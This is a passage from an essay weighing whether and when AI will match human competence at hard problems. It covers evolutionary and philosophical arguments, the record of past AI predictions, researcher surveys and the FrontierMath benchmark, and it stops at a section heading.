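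Many optimists would say that none of this matters because, as Rapaport argued, a machine can match people without copying a brain. *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of AI, gives the example of Deep Blue, which found winning chess moves in a very different way from Garry Kasparov. A program like that needs neither the brain's equations nor its starting state, but the optimist can no longer point to the brain as proof that the method works. That proof made the physical argument strong, and there is none for a different method until somebody makes it work.

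Landgrebe and Smith say optimists cite a theorem about neural networks against them. It states that a large enough network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as you like. If a mathematician's responses to problems formed such a function, some network would reproduce them. But the theorem leaves the same gap, because it doesn't show that training on a finite number of examples would ever find that network.

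### Evolution and the observers it leaves behind

Evolution seems to fill this gap, because it did find a design that works, and without any understanding. Guerzhoy used this fact against claims that producing intelligence is intractable. Others have used it as a positive reason for optimism. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. Shulman and Bostrom set out the argument roughly like this:

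1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, doing so was not extremely hard for evolution.
3. If it was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. So engineers will probably produce human-level machine intelligence before too long.

They most question the almost trivial-sounding premise that something evolution did can't have been extremely hard for it. They ask us to imagine either that human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life, or that evolution needs so much luck that it succeeds on only one such planet in 10^1000. In both cases, everyone who can ask the question lives on a planet where it succeeded. Similarly, if we interviewed only lottery winners, all of them would have bought a winning ticket, whether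 the odds were one in ten or one in a billion.

How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as though you were a random member of some group of observers. If the group is evolved intelligent beings, then every member finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, however rare such planets are. This observation has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so it doesn't favor either.

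The self-indication assumption is that, other things being equal, you should favor hypotheses on which more observers exist. Under this assumption, someone who started at even odds between easy and hard evolution would consider easy evolution about 10^1000 times as likely. Even if all the other evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times more probable, she should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolution was easy. The assumption would also make her certain that there are infinitely many observers like her, if she initially gave that idea any chance. Many people will find this a good reason to distrust the assumption and look for other evidence.

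The most useful evidence comes from evolutionary events that didn't have to happen for us to exist. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows branched off from our line about 300 million years ago, and one named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Fairly clever animals apparently evolved several times from ancestors with simple nervous systems.

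This covers only part of the path to human-level intelligence. Nervous systems evolved only once in the shared ancestry of these animals, so reaching that stage may have taken extraordinary luck. Only our own lineage went on to reach human-level intelligence, perhaps because the step is difficult, or because the first species to take it occupies the niche and prevents others from following. Octopus and crow brains may also work in ways that don't scale up.

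The timing of human evolution also suggests that intelligence probably didn't require hundreds of "hard" steps, meaning steps that would typically take longer than the whole period in which the planet can support life. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is proportional to t^n. People appeared on Earth with roughly four-fifths of its habitable period gone. Among planets where every step succeeds in time, the share that finish this early is therefore about 0.8^n, which is 21 percent for seven hard steps but about one in five billion for a hundred. Shulman and Bostrom think that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees.

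But 0.8^n depends on the number of hard steps and not on their difficulty, so even a single step with odds of one in 10^1000 would fit the timing. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument, but not severely, because the evidence rules out many specific ways intelligence might have been hard to evolve.

Even if intelligence evolved easily, engineers might find it hard to build. Shulman and Bostrom observe that inferring what engineers can do from what evolution did requires some optimism about engineers, which the argument itself can't justify. They add that anyone with enough of this optimism wouldn't need evolution as evidence.

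Instead of relying on cleverness, researchers could try rerunning evolution on a computer. By one estimate, the world's animals have about 10^25 neurons. To simulate that many neurons over a billion years of evolution and finish within a year, a computer would have to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. In 2012, ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. A century of progress at that pace would bring that year's supercomputer only to about the bottom of this range.

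Engineers could certainly be less wasteful than evolution, which wasn't directed at intelligence. Much of it went into things like the contest between parasites and immune systems. Engineers also don't have to reinvent the cell. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings might be a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25, and that they have no good way of telling which.

### Chalmers's argument and its defeaters

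Chalmers tries to get from a possible machine to one that will actually exist. He defines AI as artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's, and AI+ as artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human. He has separate arguments for each, which fit together like this:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate it, meaning to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves.
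3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. If there is AI, people will soon have an extendible method of producing it, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.
5. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long and AI+ soon afterwards.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon" means within decades. Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by behavior, so he can set aside the objection from Searle and others that an emulated brain might lack real understanding. This is the right measure here, since a proof is just as good whether or not its author understood it in Searle's sense.

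An average person can't prove an open conjecture, so AI in Chalmers's sense would not be enough to match human competence at hard problems. An optimist also needs either the extension step or an emulation of an expert. The extension step is not automatic. Chalmers notes that biological reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better doesn't give us more intelligent babies. Brain emulation has a similar limitation, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy is not a more intelligent one. He expects that emulated brains would help researchers find another method that can be extended, such as machine learning.

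Chalmers also warns that abilities may not improve together. A machine that got better at writing programs might use that skill to build machines that program even better, without getting much better at science. He suspects that enough abilities will be linked to make the result interesting, but he calls the extent of the links an open question.

Chalmers's "defeaters" are things that stop intelligent beings from using a capacity they already have to create intelligent systems. Some are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational, as when people lose interest in building such machines or governments prevent it. Chalmers thinks motivation is the most likely obstacle. Not knowing how to build the machine doesn't count as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be close to "there will be AI unless there isn't". That uncertainty is instead hidden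 in the premise that people will have the capacity to emulate a brain.

A railway tunnel under the Atlantic shows how much these qualifications matter. No law of physics forbids one, but it will be built only if engineers find a way to build it, somebody can afford it, and somebody chooses to pay for it when airplanes already exist. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance of a workable method, a 30 percent chance that the tunnel is affordable if there is a method, and a 20 percent chance that somebody goes ahead if it is affordable. The tunnel then has about a 5 percent chance of being built.

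Machines that match people have much better prospects, partly because companies are already spending enormous sums on them. Still, someone who gave each of the three conditions a 90 percent chance should be only 73 percent confident in the result. Multiplying like this can also be too pessimistic, because it covers only one method. Chalmers mentions four: emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning, and writing the program directly, which he doubts will work. If two methods were independent and each had a 50 percent chance of success, there would be a 75 percent chance that at least one succeeded. But the methods are not independent, since a war or a ban could stop all of them at once.

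Chalmers concludes that there will be AI, but his estimates of when are modest. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one-half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

### People as universal explainers

Deutsch thinks that human minds are special and that machines could match them, two views that many people assume conflict. In an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin School (2012), he wrote that the brain is the only kind of object capable of understanding that the cosmos exists, or why there are infinitely many prime numbers. He thinks people are special because they can create new explanations, by guessing and then criticizing their guesses. In his view, this makes them universal explainers, so no explanation is out of their reach in principle. But the brain is a physical object, and by the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle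 a computer can emulate whatever a physical object does. Deutsch concludes that AGI "must be possible".

He therefore believes that people differ in kind from apes and from every program that existed when he was writing, but not from every machine that could exist. He isn't a human exceptionalist in the strict sense, although he can sound like one. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) uses the word "people" for both humans and AGIs. He also applies the principle to human brains. If any universal computer can emulate any other, human brains can think anything that an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which he expects technology to equalize. A machine could then never surpass people in the way that people surpass insects. Kelly's point makes this less reassuring than it sounds, since a person can't reach an explanation that would take her ten thousand years to think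 through.

The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast raised a different objection with him. In one literacy survey, 21 to 24 percent of Americans were at the lowest level, unable to perform tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. The host asked whether these people are really universal explainers if they couldn't come up with the theory of quantum computing. A defender can reply that they lack knowledge, time or interest, not the basic ability. That may be true, but the more such allowances the defender makes, the harder it is to say what would count as evidence against the theory that people are universal explainers.

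Deutsch is confident that AGI is possible but has deep doubts about how people have been trying to build it. He told an interviewer in TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022) that AI and AGI are almost opposites, because an AI has to do what its programmers want while creative people are disobedient. His favorite example is chess. He argues that since Turing's first design in 1948, programmers have improved chess programs by restricting them ever more narrowly to moves likely to win, whereas an AGI could decide to play for an interesting position or invent another game. He expects that researchers will have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of one of his talks, *Knowledge creation and its risks*, he thinks that AGI is inevitable but very hard, that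 there is no sign it is imminent, and that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

The Riemann proof came from a trained model working with a mathematician. If such machines keep solving hard problems, they could match human competence at them without ever becoming universal explainers, even if Deutsch is right about what it takes to be a person. He could reply that a proof isn't a new explanation. That would defend his account of thinking, but the account would no longer tell us much about which problems trained machines will fail to solve.

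In the 2012 essay Deutsch also gave a reason to think the missing insight is small. Humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the information for how to do it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He wrote that a single idea might be all that is missing, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate of at most one hard step since the human and chimpanzee lines separated fits this quite well. But those few differences modified a brain that evolution had been building for hundreds of millions of years, and a programmer has to supply the rest of that brain too. A short answer may also be hard to find. The logic puzzle described earlier had an answer only 100 yeses and noes long, but trying every possibility was hopeless.

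## Past predictions and expert forecasts

Chalmers thought human-level AI more likely than not this century, and Deutsch saw no sign that it was imminent. Others have predicted specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to judge how reliable such predictions are. Optimists have often been decades too early, and doubters have also been wrong by decades, most clearly about tasks where everyone could agree on what counted as success.

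### Optimists who were too early

On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that there were now machines that could think, learn and create. In the published version of the talk, *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements.

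The chess prediction came true thirty years after its deadline, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The theorem prediction is harder to judge, because someone has to decide which theorems are important and how much human help to allow. A person who counts nothing before the Riemann hypothesis would say this prediction was 59 years late.

Simon and Newell had evidence for their predictions. With a colleague they had written a program that found proofs in logic, and other people's programs designed small electric motors or played a fair game of checkers. Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few", according to extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), but he said that programmers could now give any large, fast computer intuition and insight. He was extrapolating from a handful of successes on small problems,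 and larger problems turned out to be much harder.

A year after Kasparov's defeat, Rapaport and Simon exchanged emails about Simon's prediction that a computer would become chess champion (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998). Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in a similar position. His assessment makes sense only if he cared much more about whether a computer would become champion than about when.

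The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, wanted ten people to spend two months on making machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these in a single summer. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, point out that this was reasonable to believe in 1955. The organizers included some of the best computer scientists alive, and their plan broke the problem into sensible parts. Computers could already do mathematics that only very skilled people had managed, so nobody had much reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence, which a child can do, would turn out to be much harder for them.

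More recent optimists have made a different mistake by assuming that a machine that can do the central task of a job will soon do the whole job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research led to much of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still employ radiologists. Hinton later explained that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, decide which scans to order, and take responsibility for the result.

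Driverless cars have a similar history. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla gave its first paid rides in June 2025, in Austin, with a small fleet and an employee in each car. Waymo, a competitor, had opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but making the technology reliable enough to use in many places took longer.

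### Doubters who were wrong

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation before becoming its best-known critic, argued in 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation could never be achieved. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A translator has to work out that "pen" means a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could do this, because it would need a vast store of facts about the world, and he thought the idea of giving a machine one was absurd.

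Language models now handle sentences like this easily, roughly sixty years after he said no program would. He was right that translation requires general knowledge, but he wrongly assumed that someone would have to write it all down for the program. Programs can learn much of it from ordinary text.

In *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus ridiculed AI researchers' claims and compared the researchers to alchemists. Armstrong and his co-authors consider much of the paper astonishingly prescient. Dreyfus noticed that early successes in AI usually led to lofty claims, then unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade. He also identified ambiguity and context as the main obstacles to machines understanding language.

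Dreyfus suggested that a "boundary may be near" for digital computers, and that nothing people could then do would lead directly to intelligent machines. This looked worst in chess. Dreyfus had mocked how poorly the programs of his day played, and in 1967 he lost a game to one. Thirty years later a digital computer beat the world champion. He later said he had never called such achievements impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues judge his predictions by what he wrote at the time, which strongly suggests a limit to progress.

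In 1965 a sensible observer would probably have trusted the experts over Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, and would have been mostly wrong to do so. But most outsiders are also wrong, and nobody has found a reliable way to identify the exceptions beforehand.

The most pessimistic predictions, measured in years, were about the board game Go. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go, but it took nineteen. People closer to the work did better but were still too cautious. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a machine might need another ten years to beat a top player without a handicap. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016.

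Hut based his estimate on the assumption that a Go program would have to search through possible moves as chess programs did, and Go has far too many. AlphaGo learned which moves were worth considering. Hut, like Bar-Hillel on translation, gave good reasons why one method would fail but treated them as reasons why every method would. Simon and Newell had made the opposite mistake of assuming that methods that worked on small problems would work on large ones.

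### How ninety-five dated predictions fared

Famous predictions are a biased sample, because people remember the ones that turned out to be badly wrong. A better test is to collect as many predictions as possible and look for patterns, as Armstrong and Sotala did in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Their database contained 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year for the arrival of human-level AI. He took the midpoint of any range, and if someone gave a year with a 50 percent chance, he took that year.

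The predicted years varied widely. Even without the few beyond 2100, their standard deviation was 26 years, and they showed no sign of converging over time. Predictors most often put human-level AI about two decades away, regardless of when they were writing. More than a third of all the predictions fell between 15 and 25 years after they were made. The fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed followed the same pattern, so nothing obvious distinguished these failures from the predictions that could not yet be tested.

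The data also did not support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which the predictor's life expectancy could be estimated, only 12 gave a date within five years of the expected death.

A forecaster could say "twenty years" every year and still be consistent. Someone who thinks there is a constant 3.4 percent chance each year that somebody will find the missing idea would always put the chance of success within the next twenty years at 50 percent, however long they had already waited. There would still be a one-in-eight chance of no success after sixty years. But repeating the same estimate does suggest that forecasters weren't measuring how far away the goal was, because people who could do that would have shortened their estimates as they got closer.

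The study's most quoted result, that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's, rested on a mistake. Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, explained it in the group's *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* (2016). The database had no column for whether a person was an expert, and the researchers had instead used one that recorded whether a prediction rested on unexplained expert opinion. Anyone who gave reasons on one occasion and none on another was therefore counted as both an expert and a non-expert, as happened with Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, although the 2014 paper had repeated the finding.

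Armstrong also sorted the predictions by who made them. Among researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 54 percent of the predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead and 8 percent were for more than 75. Among other AI researchers, 27 percent were for 10 to 25 years and 23 percent for more than 75. Among people outside AI and futurism, the figures were 13 and 50 percent. These differences don't show which group knows more, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose a career working on it, and the numbers in each group are small.

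Even without the faulty comparison, there are good reasons to expect experts to be bad at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Research has found that how well experts judge depends mostly on the task. They do well when the task is repetitive, when they can break it into parts, and above all when they quickly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do the next day. Someone who predicts human-level AI in 2050 may never find out, and has never seen it arrive before.

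Armstrong and his colleagues also distinguish "grind" from "insight". Grind is progress that comes from steady work and money, such as the long improvement in computer chips, and managers can often predict it fairly well. Insight requires an idea nobody has had yet. Their example of a problem whose solution nobody could date was the Riemann hypothesis. In 2012 they took its age as a hint that a solution probably wasn't close, and it took another fourteen years. If machines need an insight of that kind to match people, a forecast based on faster computers will be much too confident.

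Forecasts that follow a measured trend have a better record, unless they extend the trend too far. Fisher and Severini recount that the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth in coal production and predicted in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Kurzweil, who stayed closer to computing, made many predictions in 1999 for 2009. Armstrong and his colleagues had nine volunteers assess 172 statements from these predictions in random order. In 42 percent of the assessments, the volunteers rated the statement true or weakly true, and in 46 percent they rated it false or weakly false. In the rest, they could not classify it.

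Getting 42 percent of specific ten-year predictions right is impressive, but an assessment Kurzweil commissioned rated 102 of 108 as correct. Armstrong and his colleagues think a forecaster who scores himself so generously isn't learning much from his mistakes, so they trust Kurzweil's trend lines more than his judgment.

### Surveys of researchers

People with nothing dramatic to say don't publish predictions, but a survey can include them and ask everyone the same question. Researchers have run such surveys for over fifty years, and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) recounts several of the early ones. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists about when computers would show adult human intelligence. Seventeen percent said twenty years, 19 percent said fifty, and 25 percent said more than fifty. The most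 distant option was both the most popular and the most accurate. As a group, the researchers were considerably more cautious than Simon had been.

Participants at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop were asked how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one percent said in more than fifty years, and another 41 percent said never.

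In a survey in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked for the years by which there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. They wrote to 549 people in four groups and received 170 replies. The groups were the participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, the participants in two conferences on AGI, the members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited AI researchers. Anyone in two groups counted in both.

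The median answers were 2022 for a 10 percent chance, 2040 for 50 percent and 2075 for 90 percent. The mean year for a 50 percent chance was 2081, because a few people gave dates centuries away and nobody could offset them with dates in the past. Four percent said the chance would never reach 50 percent, and about 17 percent said it would never reach 90 percent. The philosophers and the AGI researchers had the highest response rates, at 49 and 65 percent, but they had attended conferences organized by the people running the survey. Of the most-cited researchers, 29 percent replied, and their median year for a 50 percent chance was 2050.

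The largest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, which has questioned authors at leading AI conferences and journals four times. It asks when there will be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of the latest round, which was conducted in December 2024 but published only in September 2026. The organizers sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

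The Forecasting Research Institute puts questions to a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In spring 2026 it asked about a demanding kind of AGI, one that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

| When people answered | Who answered | What they were dating | Year with a 50 percent chance |
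|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 replies to Müller and Bostrom | Most professions, at the level of a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | First AI Impacts survey | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2022 | Second, 738 researchers | The same | 2059 |
| 2023 | Third, 2,778 researchers | The same | 2047 |
| December 2024 | Fourth, 1,580 researchers | The same | 2042 |
| December 2024 | Fourth survey, alternative question | Every occupation fully automatable | 2098 |
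| Spring 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

The group in the fifth row was probably a good deal more optimistic than the group in the first row, surveyed twelve years earlier. Their forecasts look similar, but the later group was predicting when machines would do something much more difficult. Comparisons make sense only within the AI Impacts series, where the wording stayed almost the same and the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18.

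The institute's figure of 2050 is its experts' median date for AGI on the assumption that AGI will exist before 2100, meaning that most of the panel would agree that it exists. The experts gave a median chance of 80 percent that this would happen, so a person who accepted both numbers would give only a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The institute's superforecasters, generalists with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, gave a median date of 2047 on the same assumption.

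The two dates from December 2024 are the strangest numbers in the table. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it was 56 years later. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that AI Impacts asks each question of a different random group, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But the groups were large and similar, so the wording of the questions must have caused the gap.

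*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the gap between the task and occupation forecasts in the survey's previous round to the fact that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Respondents may have reasoned this way, but the question asks when occupations *could* be automated, so adoption shouldn't affect the answer. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of tasks AI already does well, while "every occupation" makes them think of nurses and plumbers. According to the survey, the cause isn't clear.

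The headline years also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each researcher gives only three points, such as a 10 percent chance in ten years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes the two steps that turn these points into a single date: analysts fit a curve through each person's points, then combine the curves. Both steps involve judgment. For the second step, suppose half of a group is certain of 2035 and the other half is certain of 2095. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50 percent chance by any year in between, so an analyst could report almost any date in that sixty-year range, including many that nobody in the group predicted. The real surveys are not this extreme, but AI Impacts noted of the 2023 round that individuals "disagreed a lot".

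People also worry that the researchers who answer are unrepresentative. Only about 10 percent of those contacted replied to the latest survey, and 15 percent to the one before. Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, saying that the invitations hide the exact topic, the organizers pay respondents and send many reminders, and response rates near 10 percent are normal for surveys this large. In 2023 the organizers looked up details about people who hadn't replied and found that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were 16 percent less likely than average to take part. Those in this group who did take part expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so the published date may be slightly too late. Employees of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, since those companies publish less than they used to.

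So the survey probably didn't miss a large group of skeptics through self-selection. A bigger limitation is that the respondents, even if they are representative, are experts in building AI systems, not in predicting how they will develop. Grace herself says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and that they are best treated as rough estimates.

A small poll by the news site Cybernews shows how widely AI researchers' views differed by October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22 percent of the 103 researchers who answered thought that AGI (here, a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person) already existed. Another 44 percent expected it within five years, and only 4 percent thought it couldn't be achieved. Yet 52 percent said that reaching it would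 take a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66 percent thought AGI already existed or was at most five years away, at least 18 percent must have held that view while also believing a breakthrough was needed. If Armstrong and Sotala are right about insight, people can't predict such breakthroughs.

### Short-range forecasts that have come due

Some forecasts about particular tests can already be checked, unlike forecasts for 2050. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts made predictions and then tried to change each other's minds. One question was whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind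 announced scores at that level.

An event given an 8.6 percent chance should still happen about one time in twelve. But a person who had given even odds would have done much better, assigning the actual outcome about six times the probability that the experts did and about 22 times the probability that the superforecasters did. In another forecast, forecasters expected a best score of 14 percent on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, and a model reached 33 percent.

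These forecasts were all too low, but their errors are not independent. The forecasters underestimated how quickly language models would get better at reasoning through a problem, and that one mistake would make their forecasts too low for mathematics, programming and several other tests. Ten such forecasts might amount to only two or three separate pieces of evidence that people underestimate AI. The errors also come from a few years of unusually fast progress.

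The tests are also unrepresentative, because both consist of checkable problems and developers can train a model on thousands of similar ones. Hinton and Musk made short-range forecasts too, but theirs were too optimistic. They were instead predicting changes in the work people do, where a machine has to be reliable and other people have to trust it. The recent record is encouraging for optimists about theorems and algorithms but rather less relevant to medicine or management.

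Forecasters react to surprises, sometimes dramatically. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make and update predictions, the median forecast for the first general AI system was about fifty years away in 2020. By the end of 2024 it was 2031. In July 2026 it was October 2032, even though models had improved a great deal in the meantime. The median for a less demanding "weakly general" AI was then August 2028. Over seventeen years, Zeilberger's estimate for mathematics went from two hundred years to "very soon".

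If forecasters already used what they knew well, their next revision would be as likely to make the date later as earlier, because they would already have made any change they could predict. The forecast date in the AI Impacts surveys has moved earlier three times in a row, from 2061 to 2042, which may mean that researchers react too slowly to evidence of progress. But three revisions in that direction would happen by chance one time in eight, the respondents differed somewhat each time, and the Metaculus forecast has recently moved later.

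Experts also disagree about whether past rates of progress are a guide to the future, since AI systems might speed up AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely it was that the progress made between 2018 and 2024 would be compressed into two years. The median answer was 20 percent among specialists in forecasting AI and 8 percent among superforecasters. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), most of the 25 researchers interviewed expected AI to keep getting better at coding and mathematics and to turn gradually from an assistant into an autonomous developer of AI, but they disagreed about what would happen after that. Anyone forecasting 2040 has to judge how much AI will speed up AI research, which is one reason long-range forecasts are spread over decades while people largely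 agree about the next few years.

### How optimists and agnostics read the same spread

An optimist can point out that researchers disagree about when machines will match people, but hardly at all about whether they will. Very few respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey or the Cybernews poll thought that human-level machines would never come. In Müller and Bostrom's survey and all four AI Impacts surveys, the typical date for high-level machine intelligence falls within this century, although the AI Impacts question about automating every occupation produced dates of 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. Forecasts about hard, checkable problems have recently proved too low. An optimist like Simon can therefore treat even a spread of more than a century as a disagreement about timing that he doesn't need to settle.

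An agnostic will reply that this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Researchers read the same papers and use the same systems, so their opinions aren't independent. They also chose to work in AI, and people seldom devote a career to something they consider hopeless. Expert opinion can move quickly, as it has since 2006, when two-fifths of those voting at Dartmouth said never, although they were answering a harder question. If rewording a question can shift the answer by 56 years, the respondents probably have no settled view.

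The agnostic has the better case about when machines will match people. Nobody has a good record of predicting human-level AI, and forecasting it has almost every feature that makes expert judgment poor. Survey answers also vary too much with the wording of the questions to support a precise year. A reasonable person could look at this evidence and put their median estimate in the 2030s or the 2070s.

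Whether machines will ever succeed is less clear, because the record of past predictions favors optimists regardless of who is right. A single success can refute the claim that a machine will never do something, as happened with Bar-Hillel's claim, but no number of failures can refute the claim that a machine will do it eventually. The list of doubters proved wrong can therefore only grow, while an optimist who misses a deadline can still say, as Simon did, that the prediction was sound. If there were some kinds of problem that machines would never solve, the predictions of people who had said so would still be unconfirmed, so they would not be counted as successful forecasters.

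A fairer comparison would start with a list of tasks chosen in advance and count how many of them machines could do after a fixed period. The resolved forecasts come closest to this, and they support the optimists on mathematics and programming. The surveys don't help much with those fields, because their questions mostly cover all tasks or all occupations together. A researcher could expect machines to prove great theorems in 2030 and still answer 2098 because they expect plumbing to take that long. One exception, which Müller and Bostrom mention, was a 2009 poll of 21 people at an AGI conference about when a machine would do research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The median answer was 2045, only five years after the date they gave for passing the Turing test.

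## Controlled tests on hard problems

It will be hard to tell when a machine has done research worthy of a Nobel Prize, because people will disagree about how good the work is and how much of it the machine did. Controlled tests avoid most of this problem. The testers fix the tasks in advance, usually know the answers, and limit the time, tools and human help. Some also measure how well people do on the same tasks.

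*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) reduces much of the debate about AI and mathematics to the claim that some AI tools will soon manage some research tasks in some fields, at some cost, with some supervision and some rate of success. This claim ranges from nearly trivial to techno-optimistic about mathematics, depending on how large each "some" is. A controlled test replaces several of these "some"s with numbers.

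### Problems with one correct answer

FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred original problems that expert mathematicians wrote for the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. Tier 4 contains the research-level problems.

Each answer is a number or a symbolic expression, so a program can mark it. The model receives the problem and the type of answer expected, can run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time, and then submits its answer. The score depends only on that answer, so a model can get credit for spotting a pattern it hasn't proved.

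When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that its problems had become too easy to be useful for comparing the best models.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. By June the figure was 42 percent. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected twelve problems and removed seven, which left 43.

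Mistakes of this kind mostly lower scores, because a model that solves a problem gets no credit if the official answer is wrong. If all nineteen faulty problems had been like that, a flawless mathematician would have scored only 62 percent on the original fifty. In January 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page, Epoch AI found a fault in how it had graded one problem and gave credit to five versions of OpenAI's models that had already solved it. Better marking can't explain most of the rise, though, because even if the best model of July 2025 had deserved credit for every faulty problem, its score would have been about 43 percent.

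OpenAI's role is a more serious worry. The company funded FrontierMath, and *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has access to some of the problems and solutions. That access makes the result less convincing, though it doesn't show that OpenAI trained its models on them.

### Unfamiliar games and the software around a model

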